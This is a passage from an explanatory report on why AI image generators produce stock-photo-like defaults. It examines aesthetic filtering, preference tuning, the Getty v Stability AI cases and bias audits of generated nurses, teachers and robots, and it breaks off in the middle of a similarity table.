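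Most users rarely see these pictures, because a familiar word in the prompt usually outweighs the unknown ones. The pictures reveal gaps in a generator's vocabulary, whereas the female nurse is the default for "nurse", a word that appears in a great many captions.

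## How aesthetic scores and user ratings select a look

Before training a generator, many developers remove captioned pictures that people would probably find dull or ugly. After training, they adjust the generator towards outputs that people prefer. Both steps apply to every subject, so they could explain why generated pictures of very different things have similar light, colour and framing.

### The LAION aesthetic predictor

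An aesthetic predictor is a model that estimates how much people would like a picture. LAION made a widely used one in 2022. LAION's founder, Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains that it predicts the rating people would give a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. CLIP first turns the picture into a vector, v, and the predictor adds up the numbers in that vector with a fixed weight for each:

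score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + b

Training sets the weights and the constant b so that the scores come close to real ratings. The model doesn't use the caption, and its weights are the same for every subject. If a blurred background raises the score of a flower, it will probably raise the score of a nurse too. Schuhmann also tried more complex models, and some matched the ratings slightly better, but he preferred how the simple one ranked LAION's pictures.

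Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the 428,632 rated pictures behind the predictor to three sources.

| Source | Pictures | Share | Median ratings per picture | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from dpchallenge.com, an amateur contest site | 255,530 | 60% | 201 | Members of the site |
| Generated images | 146,372 | 34% | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
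| Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 1 | 18 volunteers |

The 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87.4 percent of the ratings of generated images. The contest photographs had far more voters, but those voters judged how well a picture suited its contest's theme. Photographs in contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower marks, so a predictor trained on the marks may treat a cheerful subject as a sign of quality. Voters disagreed most about unconventional pictures, but LAION used only the average mark, which can be the same for a picture that everyone finds ordinary and one that half the voters love and half hate.

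LAION then scored the 2.37 billion pictures in LAION-5B with English captions and published overlapping subsets.

| Minimum score | Pictures | Share of the English set |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it only on pictures that scored 5 or more. This cutoff excluded three quarters of the pictures with English captions, and the scores rested partly on the taste of a few hundred people. According to Taylor and colleagues, companies have also used the predictor to choose pictures for their private datasets, and researchers use it to judge generated images.

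### What the predictor scores highly

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on about 330,000 artworks from two collections and counted 6.5 or above as a high score, as many researchers do. In WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art, cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39 percent of the pictures but 73 percent of the high-scoring ones. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.5. The predictor gave high scores to 208 of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, known for French street scenes, and to one of the 762 by Pablo Picasso.

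Only 177 of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York had an aesthetic score of 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, more than half by Hokusai. No work from the museum's African, Oceanian, ancient American, Islamic or Egyptian departments scored that high. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial gaze, a judgement of the world's art by white Western taste.

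The museum results also fit a simpler explanation, that the predictor seems to score flat pictures of a scene higher than photographs of an object. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, had no high scorers either and the lowest median score of any department. European sculpture and decorative arts had one high scorer in 37,709. Both departments hold mostly statues, pots and furniture. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in scoring between scenes and objects may explain part of the gap. It would also lower the scores of many stock photographs, such as those of a calculator or an apple on a white background.

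In a random sample of pictures from all three collections, including LAION's, 27 scored 6.5 or more. Of these, 11 showed landscapes or nature, nine showed cities and seven showed people. People were most common in the next band down, from 5.5 to 6.5, where they appeared in 20 of 30 pictures.

For LAION's own subsets, the researchers searched the captions for terms that describe groups of people. For each term they calculated

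PMI = log (share of captions scoring 6.5 or more that contain the term ÷ share of all captions that contain it)

A value above zero means that a term is more common among the high scorers than chance would predict. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions. Terms for men and for LGBTQ people fell below zero, and "transgender" appeared only nine times. Terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians had higher values than terms for Jews and Muslims.

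This method counts words in captions, and a caption containing "women" may belong to a picture of women's shoes. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions state the sex of women more often than that of men, but this should affect both shares in the formula and largely cancel out. Krea, a company that makes image tools, used a different method and also reported that the predictor strongly favours pictures of women, as well as blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Many stock portraits would fit this description.

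### Stock sites lose ground at the top

Taylor and colleagues found that stock sites became less prominent as the minimum score rose, which suggests that the predictor does not simply reward stock photography. Among pictures scoring 4.5 or more, the 25 most common sites supplied about 36 percent of the pictures and were mainly online shops, stock sites such as Getty Images, and web hosts. Among those scoring 6.5 or more, the top 25 supplied about 52 percent. Thirteen sites appeared in both lists. The other 12 in the higher-scoring list were mostly places where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, including DeviantArt, Redbubble, Flickr and 500px.

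This makes sense given who rated the pictures. Contest photographers admire pictures of a misty harbour at dawn, whereas stock libraries earn money from pictures of office meetings. The two groups overlap, since Getty used to license work from Flickr, and one of the top 25 sites in the strictest set belongs to a small photographic agency. But hobbyists' taste for glowing light and neat composition could have shaped the generators without any influence from the stock trade.

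The strictest set contributed little to the first Stable Diffusion, whose training subset contained half of the broad set and nearly a thousand times as many pictures as the strictest one. Researchers mostly use the strictest set for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller collection. *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* reports that Baio and Willison's domain count came from pictures scoring 6 or more. If stock sites' share falls as scores rise, their share of Stable Diffusion's training pictures was probably higher than the 6.7 percent in that count.

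### Tuning on human preferences

Most of the leading open generators have also gone through preference tuning, in which developers collect people's choices between generated pictures and adjust the model to produce more pictures like the chosen ones. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares the instructions given to raters for three datasets of such choices. Pick-a-Pic users saw two pictures and clicked the one they preferred. HPD raters ranked four pictures on a mixture of personal appeal, image quality and match to the prompt. ImageReward's instructions put the least emphasis on taste, and its raters judged match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness.

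Developers usually train a reward model on these choices, which gives any picture a score, s. A common version assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If picture A scores one point more than picture B, the reward model predicts that 73 percent of people will prefer A. The developer then adjusts the generator so that its pictures score higher. The reward model learns whatever influenced people's choices, including things the developer never meant to ask about.

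Mannering and colleagues tested whether a face's attractiveness affects how people rank images. They asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Each person then rated how attractive the faces were. Between the two real photographs in each set, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about image quality (p = 0.0018). The effect was larger when the instructions asked for their aesthetic preference.

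The reward models had the same bias. The researchers used software to change 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time, and scored the results. For four of the five models trained on human preferences, "attractive" was the feature that correlated most closely with the score, at between 0.49 and 0.68. For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30. The LAION predictor, which they included for comparison, did not show this pattern, and its scores correlated most strongly with blond hair and a pointed nose. The good-looking faces in generated images therefore probably come more from preference tuning than from the filtering of training pictures.

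Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one of these reward models made its faces more attractive, younger and more often female. The researchers also tried the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", using a reward model meant to improve the match between picture and prompt to steer the starting noise for 20 steps. One generator's faces became more attractive instead, rising from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale of predicted attractiveness from 0 to 1.

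In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues used the same steering method to study ethnicity. For prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", they started with noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman, steered it towards a higher score, and classified the person again. Of the people who had not looked white at the start, 89.2 percent looked white after steering with the reward model HPS, and 76.1 percent did with ImageReward. People who had looked white at the start nearly always still did.

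Effects on sex were less consistent. ImageReward turned more than 39 percent of the women into men, while Mannering and colleagues found more women after tuning on a different reward model. Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored matched pictures of men and women with occupation prompts, and the reward models tended to give higher scores to the sex that holds most jobs in that occupation in American labour statistics. Kay and colleagues saw a similar pattern when people chose pictures for a presentation. PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, also raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

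Steering a single picture towards a single score is a more extreme test than ordinary tuning, which spreads its effect over many prompts and often several rewards. The direction of the shifts is still informative because developers have used these same reward models for tuning. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic preferences from human choices into reward models and examines their effect on video generators.

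### Why many tastes produce one look

Combining people's tastes narrows the results, even though those tastes differ. In an invented example, three equal groups of users rate four pictures of a nurse.

| Picture | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grainy black and white | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Ink drawing | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Snapshot with harsh flash | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Softly lit, smiling portrait | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

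Suppose three groups of users rate a set of pictures. A portrait is nobody's favourite, but it has the highest average score and beats every other picture by two groups to one. A reward model that gives each picture one score for all users can only learn that the portrait is best. Microstock also rewards widely acceptable pictures.

Tuning narrows the look further than filtering does, because a filter that keeps everything above a score of 5 still leaves 600 million different pictures, while tuning keeps pushing the generator towards whatever scores highest. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes this happening in a program that expands users' short prompts before Krea's generator draws them. When trained only for high scores, such programs can settle on "a single safe, high-reward house style". The team added a reward for variety and found that the pictures quickly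 became more alike whenever that reward's weight dropped too low.

### Platform realism

In *Platform Realism*, the media scholar Roland Meyer describes how user ratings might produce a stock-like look. He gave Midjourney the one-word prompt "family" in March and June 2023. Midjourney had been known for an exaggerated illustration style, but version 5, released that March, returned pictures that looked like generic stock photographs and showed more ethnic variety than before. By June, with version 5.2, the families were white again. Meyer dates this change to version 5.1 and thinks Midjourney's customers had not liked the variety.

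This was an informal test with one word and a handful of pictures. Midjourney did not publish what it had changed, so the explanation is a guess. New training data or a different guidance setting could also have changed the families. The test does show that a stock-photo look and a mostly white cast can change independently.

Meyer uses Jacob Birken's term "platform realism" for "a second-order aesthetic of generic images". Such pictures look realistic because they match their descriptions, meet viewers' expectations and resemble existing pictures. Stock photography pairs pictures with concepts, and a generator does this on demand. Given a prompt for a sunny park, it combines patterns associated with "park" and "sunny" into a picture of a place that never existed.

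In Frosh's account of the stock trade, photographers, agencies and clients each guess what the next person will want. Meyer adds a feedback loop, in which Midjourney can record which pictures its users enlarge, share or ignore, and use those reactions to adjust the generator. Corbis had long ranked its pictures too, as Meyer notes, but people still decided what to photograph next. In Meyer's loop nobody has to make that decision, and the generator learns only from reactions to pictures it has already made.

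He also argues that the result is nostalgic, because a generator can draw only on pictures that existed when its training ended. He is less convincing about whose taste the loop serves. He describes the audience as mostly white, young, male and Western, which fits what is known about the people who rated pictures for LAION, but he gives no figures for Midjourney's paying customers.

### The look of newer generators

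In *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, Goree compared pixel-by-pixel averages of large sets of pictures. In the Midjourney average, the top third was blue around the edges, as if the pictures followed the rule of thirds that beginning photographers learn. The average of real photographs from Google Images did not show this pattern. Midjourney's pictures also had much less fine texture. Goree thinks the selection of training pictures is only part of the cause. He thinks that removing noise also removes small imperfections, and that steering pictures towards a text prompt matters most.

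An experiment by the art historian Noam Elcott and his colleague Tim Trombley suggests that AI image generators don't have to produce such smooth pictures. They asked Stable Diffusion XL to imitate Dorothea Lange, who photographed rural poverty in the 1930s, in a picture of a mother and child on a truck. The woman had airbrushed skin, a wide white smile and clean clothes. After they fine-tuned the generator on about 1,000 of Lange's photographs, its picture was much closer to her style, although the hands were still wrong. In *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI's Mysterious "Black Box"?*, published by Aperture, they attribute the first picture's look to aesthetic scoring. The experiment cannot confirm this, because fine-tuning on Lange's work would have made the pictures rougher regardless of why they were smooth.

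Elcott and Trombley found that later generators, including DALL·E 3 and Flux, drew hands far better but made pictures that looked even less like Lange's. By 2025, avoiding the polished look had become a selling point. In *FLUX.1 Krea*, Black Forest Labs advertised a generator that overcame the oversaturated "AI look". Krea (2026) still described the usual output of other companies' models as "polished, safe, and nice". Both companies had reason to exaggerate because they were selling an alternative, but Krea's technical report describes what the company did differently. It used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, reasoning that a filter may reject motion blur that the photographer intended.

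Krea still fine-tuned its model on a small set of pictures chosen for their beauty, collected preferences from its own staff, and relied mainly on a general aesthetic reward in the last stage of training. The default look in 2026 therefore depends more on which company's taste guided the tuning, and less on the single predictor that LAION released in 2022.

Newer generators can also make unflattering pictures on request. Mannering and colleagues gave GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, a blurred version of an attractive face that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had made and asked for an unattractive face, which it produced. All four reward models in the comparison still scored the Stable Diffusion picture higher, despite its visible flaws. Tuning GPT-Image-2 on those scores would push it back towards attractive faces.

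## Testing whether the defaults come from stock photography

Generated pictures could have come to resemble stock photographs in four ways. Developers may have trained a generator on files from stock libraries, either scraped previews or licensed originals. They may have trained it on pictures from newspapers, blogs and company websites that had bought stock photographs. They may have started with a mixed supply of pictures and selected for a stock-like look through aesthetic filters and preference tuning. Or photographers, editors and web users may share the same stereotypes, so that libraries and generators both show nurses as women without one having learned it from the other.

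These explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen if a developer trained the same generator again without stock pictures.

| Explanation | Without files from stock sites | Without copies on other sites as well | Other signs to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock files | Defaults change | Little further change | Traces of particular libraries, such as watermarks |
| A web illustrated with stock | Little change | Defaults change | Stock poses without watermarks |
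| Filtering and tuning | Look stays the same | Look stays the same | Similar light and colour for every subject |
| Shared stereotypes | People stay the same | People stay the same | Similar imbalances in pictures unconnected with stock |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, because the people, the staging and the look may have separate causes. In Meyer's Midjourney test, for instance, the families kept their stock-photo look while their ethnic mix changed.

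### Watermarks

Getty and iStock each put a translucent grey banner with their name over every preview on their sites. Soon after Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, users noticed smeared versions of these banners in the pictures it generated.

The fullest record of these watermarks is in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a judgment of the High Court of England and Wales. One user asked for "photo of two girls hugging" and got a Getty banner. Another asked for a Japanese temple garden and found something like the banner on half of the results. A third complained that more than half of the pictures from one prompt had an iStock watermark.

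The technical experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion reproduced the watermark because it had trained on pictures that carried it, probably many different ones. If it had seen a single watermarked picture over and over, it would have memorised the whole picture and not only the banner. This is strong evidence that stock libraries' previews went into the training data.

A Getty banner in a generated image is much weaker evidence about how generators depict people than about whether they were trained on Getty previews. The banner is easy to learn because it is nearly identical on every preview, while the people underneath all differ. A generator could pick up the banner from Getty and still learn what a temple garden looks like mostly from tourists' photographs.

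The phrases that most reliably produced watermarks had little to do with staged photographs of people. "Vector art", a kind of digital illustration, produced iStock watermarks, and "news photo" produced Getty's. Getty's side also tested captions copied from its website, such as one about Barack Obama reviewing troops, but these all came from its news and events coverage. Getty puts the same banner on news and stock photographs, so a Getty watermark on a generated picture doesn't show which kind the generator had learned from.

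The two sides' tests also give very different impressions of how common the watermarks were. Getty's team chose prompts it thought would produce them, and the experts agreed that this probably overstated the problem. Stability ran 1,000 prompts, picked at random from a public collection of real users' prompts, through four versions of the generator and got no watermarks. The experts thought this probably understated the problem, partly because the collection may lean towards artists. Internal messages suggest the rate depended on the subject. Before the first release, a Stability employee reported a watermark in about one in 20 to 25 architectural pictures.

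Later versions of Stable Diffusion offer a rough test of whether the defaults depend on watermarked previews. Stability removed watermarked pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion XL. Getty's side then tried 2,600 times to produce a watermark with that version and another late one, using prompts designed for the purpose. None of the attempts worked, although separate tests with captions from Getty's site produced four watermarks. Stable Diffusion XL still made 94.6 percent of nurses women in Ding and colleagues' test, so lopsided defaults evidently don't require many watermarked previews.

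This result does not count against the second explanation. When a watermark appeared during the development of Stable Diffusion XL, someone in a company chat blamed "people copying Getty images to Pinterest". Newspapers and businesses that pay for stock photographs publish them without watermarks, so a watermark filter would not remove those copies.

### Getty Images against Stability AI

Getty sued Stability AI in the United Kingdom and the United States in 2023. In its Delaware complaint, Getty alleged that Stability had copied more than 12 million photographs and their captions to build a competing business.

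In the British case, which went to trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. After Stability blocked the prompts that had produced particular generated pictures, Getty dropped its claim that those pictures copied its photographs. Dropping these two claims also ended its claim about its database rights.

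The judge, Joanna Smith, ruled on the two main remaining issues on 4 November 2025. Getty won part of its trade mark claim, over iStock watermarks produced by the first versions of Stable Diffusion and Getty watermarks produced by version 2. Smith called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Smith rejected this because the model does not store any of Getty's pictures. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes her description of the model's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

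That finding does not count against the inheritance of conventions, because a generator can learn a convention without storing any of the pictures that share it. Copyright law, as Malevé notes, protects particular expressions and not ideas, so a court could settle every claim in the case without considering why the generator shows nurses smiling.

The judgment does improve the estimate of how many stock pictures were available for training. Stability admitted that the English part of LAION-5B included about 12.3 million Getty items. Smith declined to find how many of them Stability had used, since filters removed some pictures before training. Out of roughly 2.3 billion English pairs, 12.3 million is

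12.3 ÷ 2,300 = 0.53 percent

Getty and iStock supplied 0.31 percent of the high-scoring pictures in Baio and Willison's sample. If the sample undercounted the other stock sites to the same degree, their combined share of the English pairs would be about 11 percent instead of 6.7 percent. This estimate extrapolates from one company, and the admitted total may include copies of Getty's pictures on other sites.

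In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a further ruling by the High Court of England and Wales that December, Smith allowed Getty to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy, which no court had considered before. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, and insisted that her order record how Getty had abandoned the training claim, so that nobody could later say the court had decided it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

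The American case can still address training directly. It is now in federal court in northern California, where Stability asked Judge Trina Thompson to dismiss six of Getty's seven claims. She dismissed one in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that the claims of copyright infringement, trademark infringement and unfair competition will go forward.

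The dismissed claim, which requires proof of intent, accused Stability of attaching false copyright information to pictures. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images mostly wins surviving motion to dismiss claims* (2026) quotes the judge as reasoning that Getty's complaint appeared to concede that the distorted watermarks were accidental by-products of training. Getty may amend the claim. This explanation of the watermarks agrees with what the experts said in London.

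### What a close resemblance shows

Getty's Delaware complaint printed Getty photographs beside generated pictures to show the likeness. One pair showed two footballers in mid-air, graceful in the photograph but misshapen in the generated version, which had a garbled Getty banner across them. Malevé thinks such comparisons are a problem for Getty either way, because no magazine would buy a grotesque imitation in place of the photograph, and a convincing one might lead a judge to conclude that Getty's pictures are "so banal and generic that they hardly deserve protection".

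It is hard to trace a generator's defaults to their source by eye. A generator learns from what thousands of pictures have in common, so any single picture has little influence. A likeness also reveals less about its source when the original is more generic. If a generated nurse in a bright corridor closely resembles a photograph on Getty's site, it probably also resembles photographs on Shutterstock, on 123RF and in a hospital's own brochure.

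An odd detail such as the watermark is more informative than folded arms and a smile, because few suppliers would share it. That is why the watermark convinced the experts.

### Six hundred smiling people

Another approach is to count the people in stock photographs and in generated pictures to see whether the imbalances match. In *AI, Stock Photography, and Image Banks*, Freixa, Redondo-Arolas and colleagues (2025) compared 600 pictures from four sources: ordinary stock photographs from Shutterstock and Getty, Stable Diffusion pictures from Lexica, and pictures from the AI-generated section of Adobe Stock. They used the same wording across the sources, such as "Photography of a smiling person in [location]", and recorded apparent gender, age and ethnicity along with signs of stereotyping.

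The ordinary stock photographs showed too many women, while the generated pictures were closer to an even split. The generated pictures favoured younger people, and the stock photographs favoured adults. White people dominated all four sources, although the generated pictures included slightly more Black people. No picture showed a person with a disability. Make-up, accessories and leisure activities were common in all four sources, and few people were shown working.

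The gender result counts against simple copying. If generators had learned what a "smiling person" looks like mainly from stock libraries, they should have inherited the surplus of women that Thurlow and colleagues also found among teenagers. But guidance could explain part of the difference, because Kim and colleagues found that it shrinks a small female majority in some generators.

The younger faces fit better with preference tuning, which made people younger in Mannering and colleagues' experiment. But that tuning also produced more women, an increase the generated pictures in this comparison do not show. Both patterns may also reflect the choices of the people who made the pictures. Contributors to Adobe Stock write their own prompts and upload the results they expect to sell, so their pictures are not a generator's raw default.

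The features that all four sources share are harder to interpret. The people shown were mostly white and had no visible disabilities, which the first, second and fourth explanations all predict. The smiles don't help distinguish between the explanations, because the researchers asked for them.

### Robots as a test case

Pictures of artificial intelligence are a useful test because the usual stock images have little to do with the subject. Most news articles about AI concern software that finds patterns in data, but publishers often illustrate them with stock images of humanoid robots, floating numbers on a blue background, or a robot arm shaking a human hand. A generator that draws a robot for "artificial intelligence" is following that convention rather than showing what AI usually is.

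AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* reports a test from 2022, when Stable Diffusion was new. The newsletter generated 20 pictures for each of four prompts: "artificial intelligence", "artificial intelligence in healthcare", "artificial intelligence in science", and a request for a news article's cover image. More than 90 percent of the pictures for every prompt contained humanoid figures. Only one in 20 pictures for the healthcare and science prompts had anything to do with either field.

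On Shutterstock, 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" showed humanoids or robots. The generator's images were more stereotyped than the library's, which AI Snake Oil takes as a hint of amplification. The samples are small, and the search results weren't drawn at random from the library, but the gap is wide.

Guidance could produce a gap of this size, because robots are rare in pictures generally. Suppose that 55 percent of the training pictures captioned "artificial intelligence" show robots, in line with Shutterstock's results, and that 1 percent of all pictures do. At w = 2, a low setting, the formula for guidance given earlier yields

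weight for robots = 0.55 × (0.55 ÷ 0.01) = 30.25

weight for everything else = 0.45 × (0.45 ÷ 0.99) = 0.20

so robots would appear in about 99 percent of the results. Real generators follow the formula only loosely. Still, a generator trained on ordinary stock pictures could easily exceed the stereotype it learned, so the gap between 11 in 20 and more than 90 percent is no argument against stock as the source.

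Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning" in the prompt made the robots disappear, although most of the pictures were unusable. The convention of showing robots is therefore tied to the phrase "artificial intelligence" rather than to the technology, as one would expect if the generator had learned it from captions.

The newsletter AI Snake Oil suggests that stock photographs in the training data could be one reason for the robots, and points to the watermarks as evidence that the data included such photographs. It recommends training on fewer of them. That might work, but news sites have published many of the same pictures, and people's association of AI with robots is older than stock photography and extends beyond it. In a British survey that the newsletter cites, 25 percent of people defined AI as robots. The test is good evidence that generators repeat a convention found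 in stock libraries, but weaker evidence that they learned it there.

### Generators trained only on licensed stock

Getty's own generator should be the cleanest test case. According to the London judgment, it was trained on Getty's creative library of stock photographs, illustrations and video, and not on its news pictures. Adobe's first Firefly model is a less clean case because it was not trained only on stock.

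Getty's generator would probably show most teenagers as white, as its library does, unless Getty had chosen a more even training set or adjusted the results afterwards. An audit would therefore measure the effects of Getty's policy as much as those of its archive.

Even an uncorrected generator would provide only a partial test. If it produced the same nurses as Stable Diffusion, that would show stock photographs are enough to create the default, but other pictures might create it too. A difference would be stronger evidence. If Getty's nurses were half men and Stable Diffusion's were nearly all women, Stable Diffusion must have learned its default elsewhere or developed it during selection or sampling.

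The audit would need to give both generators identical prompts, because their users word prompts differently. An exhibit in the London case compared users' prompts with captions on Getty's websites. About 15 in every 10,000 prompts to Getty's generator matched a caption for five words or more, compared with one in 10,000 for Stability's. Stability's single match was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. People who use a stock library's tool sometimes write like stock contributors, and that alone will make their results look more like stock.

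### Training with and without stock

The most direct test would be to train one generator several times and change only the pictures it learns from. It would need at least four versions of the training data:

- the full collection
- the collection without files from stock sites
- the collection without those files or any copies of them on other sites
- the full collection minus an equal number of pictures chosen at random

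The last version is a control, since a generator might change simply because it has less training data. Researchers would also have to train more than one model on each version, because two models can differ slightly even when trained on the same data.

They would then generate pictures from short prompts such as "a nurse" and measure the people, the staging and the look separately. Repeating the comparison before and after preference tuning would test the third explanation. If the soft light and blurred backgrounds appeared only after tuning, stock pictures would not be their main source.

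The effect on who appears might be small. Let s be the share of "nurse" pictures that come from stock sites. Removing them changes the share of women in the training data by

change = s × (share of women in stock − share of women elsewhere)

Suppose that women appear in 96 percent of stock pictures of nurses and 78 percent of the others. If s is 11 percent, the estimate above for all subjects, removing stock would lower the overall share of women from about 80 to 78 percent. Even if every nurse in stock were a woman and every nurse in the other pictures a man, the change could not exceed 11 points. Stock could have a large effect on the default only if it makes up a much larger share of the pictures with generic captions, as Seshadri and colleagues' "smiling teacher" captions suggest it might. If s were 50 percent, removing stock would lower the share of women from 87 to 78 percent.

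A study would have to be large enough to see such differences. The usual formula for comparing two percentages, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, gives the number of pictures needed from each model:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 87 to 78 percent takes about 280 pictures per prompt, and detecting a fall from 80 to 78 takes about 6,500. Many published audits generate a few hundred pictures or fewer, which is enough to find a lopsided default but too few to trace a small part of it to one source.

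Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text encoder that had already been trained on captioned pictures. Any stock photographs among those would still influence the result, so researchers would need to train a new encoder as well. They would also need a way to recognise stock pictures on other websites, ideally by matching them against the libraries' full catalogues, which the libraries would have to provide.

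Removing every copy of a stock photograph from the training data would still leave pictures that imitate stock. A hospital photographer who asks a nurse to fold her arms and smile may have learned the pose from stock photographs, but the picture would not be in any stock catalogue.

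## What audits of generator outputs measure and find

Researchers audit an image generator to measure its defaults. They generate many pictures from fixed prompts, count what the pictures show, and compare the counts with some standard. They can do this without knowing where the defaults came from, even for commercial products whose developers disclose nothing about their training data.

### How an audit works

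Auditors start with prompts that leave some details unspecified. Most audits have used occupations, partly because governments publish figures on who does each job. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range, using 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs, with 200 images per prompt from each of five open models.

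People or software must then label the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues used one model to find each person and crop the picture to them, so that a second model could classify the person as female, male or unclear without being influenced by a background such as a kitchen or garage. Such labels record how a person looks to the labeller, since a generated person has no identity to report.

Finally, the auditor compares the result with a baseline, such as labour statistics, an equal split or image search results. The choice of baseline can determine the audit's conclusion, though auditors often present it as a technical detail.

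### Ninety-six women in 100 pictures

Suppose that an auditor asks a generator for "a nurse" 100 times, and that a labeller reads 96 of the people as women. Another 100 pictures would give a slightly different count. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range that probably contains the generator's long-run share:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.96, n is 100, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, which gives a range of 90 to 98 percent. The table compares this range with three baselines. The search figure is invented, and the workforce figure is for the United States in 2025.

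| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses in the United States | 87.3% | +9 points | Somewhat too many women |
| Equal split | 50% | +46 points | Far too many women |
| First 100 image search results | 93% | +3 points | No detectable difference |

The pictures are the same in every row. An auditor who compared them with the workforce would report that the generator exaggerates a real imbalance and shows fewer than a third as many male nurses as it should. An auditor who compared them with image search results would report that the generator is no more skewed than the pictures people already see. The search results are also a sample, so that three-point difference has a margin of error of about six points either way.

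The number of pictures also matters. If the auditor had made only 20 pictures and 19 had shown women, the range would run from 76 to 99 percent. That range includes the workforce figure, so the audit could not show any exaggeration.

Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. If the labeller misreads a share e of the people in each direction, then

observed share = true share × (1 − e) + (1 − true share) × e

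Gupta and Brown checked their software by eye and found an error rate of 4 percent. At that rate, a generator that drew only women would appear to draw 96 percent women. All four male nurses in the example could therefore be women whom the software misclassified.

Real audits have the same problem with baselines. In Gupta and Brown's results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 55 of 100 generated teachers were women, which is within the margin of error of an equal split but 19 points below the 74 percent in their American labour figures. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46 percent women, which combines American janitors and building cleaners, at about 29 percent, with maids and housekeepers, at 89 percent. Their 48 percent average for "scientist" combines physicists, at about 20 percent, with psychologists, at about 75 percent.

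For ethnicity, auditors often use a census. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) takes prompts that hint at a group without naming it, such as "person with the last name Chen", and compares the pictures with the United States census for that surname, place or job. It reports the total variation distance,

distance = ½ × Σ |share in the pictures − share in the census|

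which is the proportion of pictures that would have to show someone of another race for the two to match. The closest models, Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, averaged about 0.31. Imagen 4 Fast never reached the census share of Black people for any prompt where that share was above 5 percent.

### The first audits

Bianchi and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion in 2022, a few months after its release. They used the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by an occupation or a description, and made 100 pictures for each. They labelled the faces using CLIP, the model that also encodes prompts for Stable Diffusion. For each gender and race, they averaged CLIP's vectors for photographs of people who had identified themselves that way, then gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. This method labelled every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman, although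 women are only a modest majority of American flight attendants in the labour figures they used.

If CLIP associates nurses with women, that association can affect both the picture and the label CLIP gives it. CLIP also had to label each face as male or female and as white, Black or Asian, so a Latino face received one of those three racial labels. These problems make the 100 percent figures less exact than they look, but the figures are too extreme for the problems to explain the whole skew.

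Bianchi and colleagues also audited objects. They generated pictures of household things with and without a continent named in the prompt, then used CLIP to find which continent's version each picture made without one most resembled. The closest match was North America for 99 percent of front doors and 96 percent of kitchens.

When Bianchi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of an African man and his mansion", it produced a simple or broken building. A Google search for the same subject returned a picture of a man in opulent African clothes in front of an ornate house. They concluded that the generator could be more stereotyped than the standards of stock photography would allow.

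*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) studied Stable Diffusion 2.1 using 136 prompts, with 50 pictures for each. It measured how closely pictures of "a person" resembled pictures made from more specific prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical, rather than labelling faces.

| Compared with "a person" | Average similarity |
|---|---|
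| A man | 0.64 |
| A woman | 0.59 |
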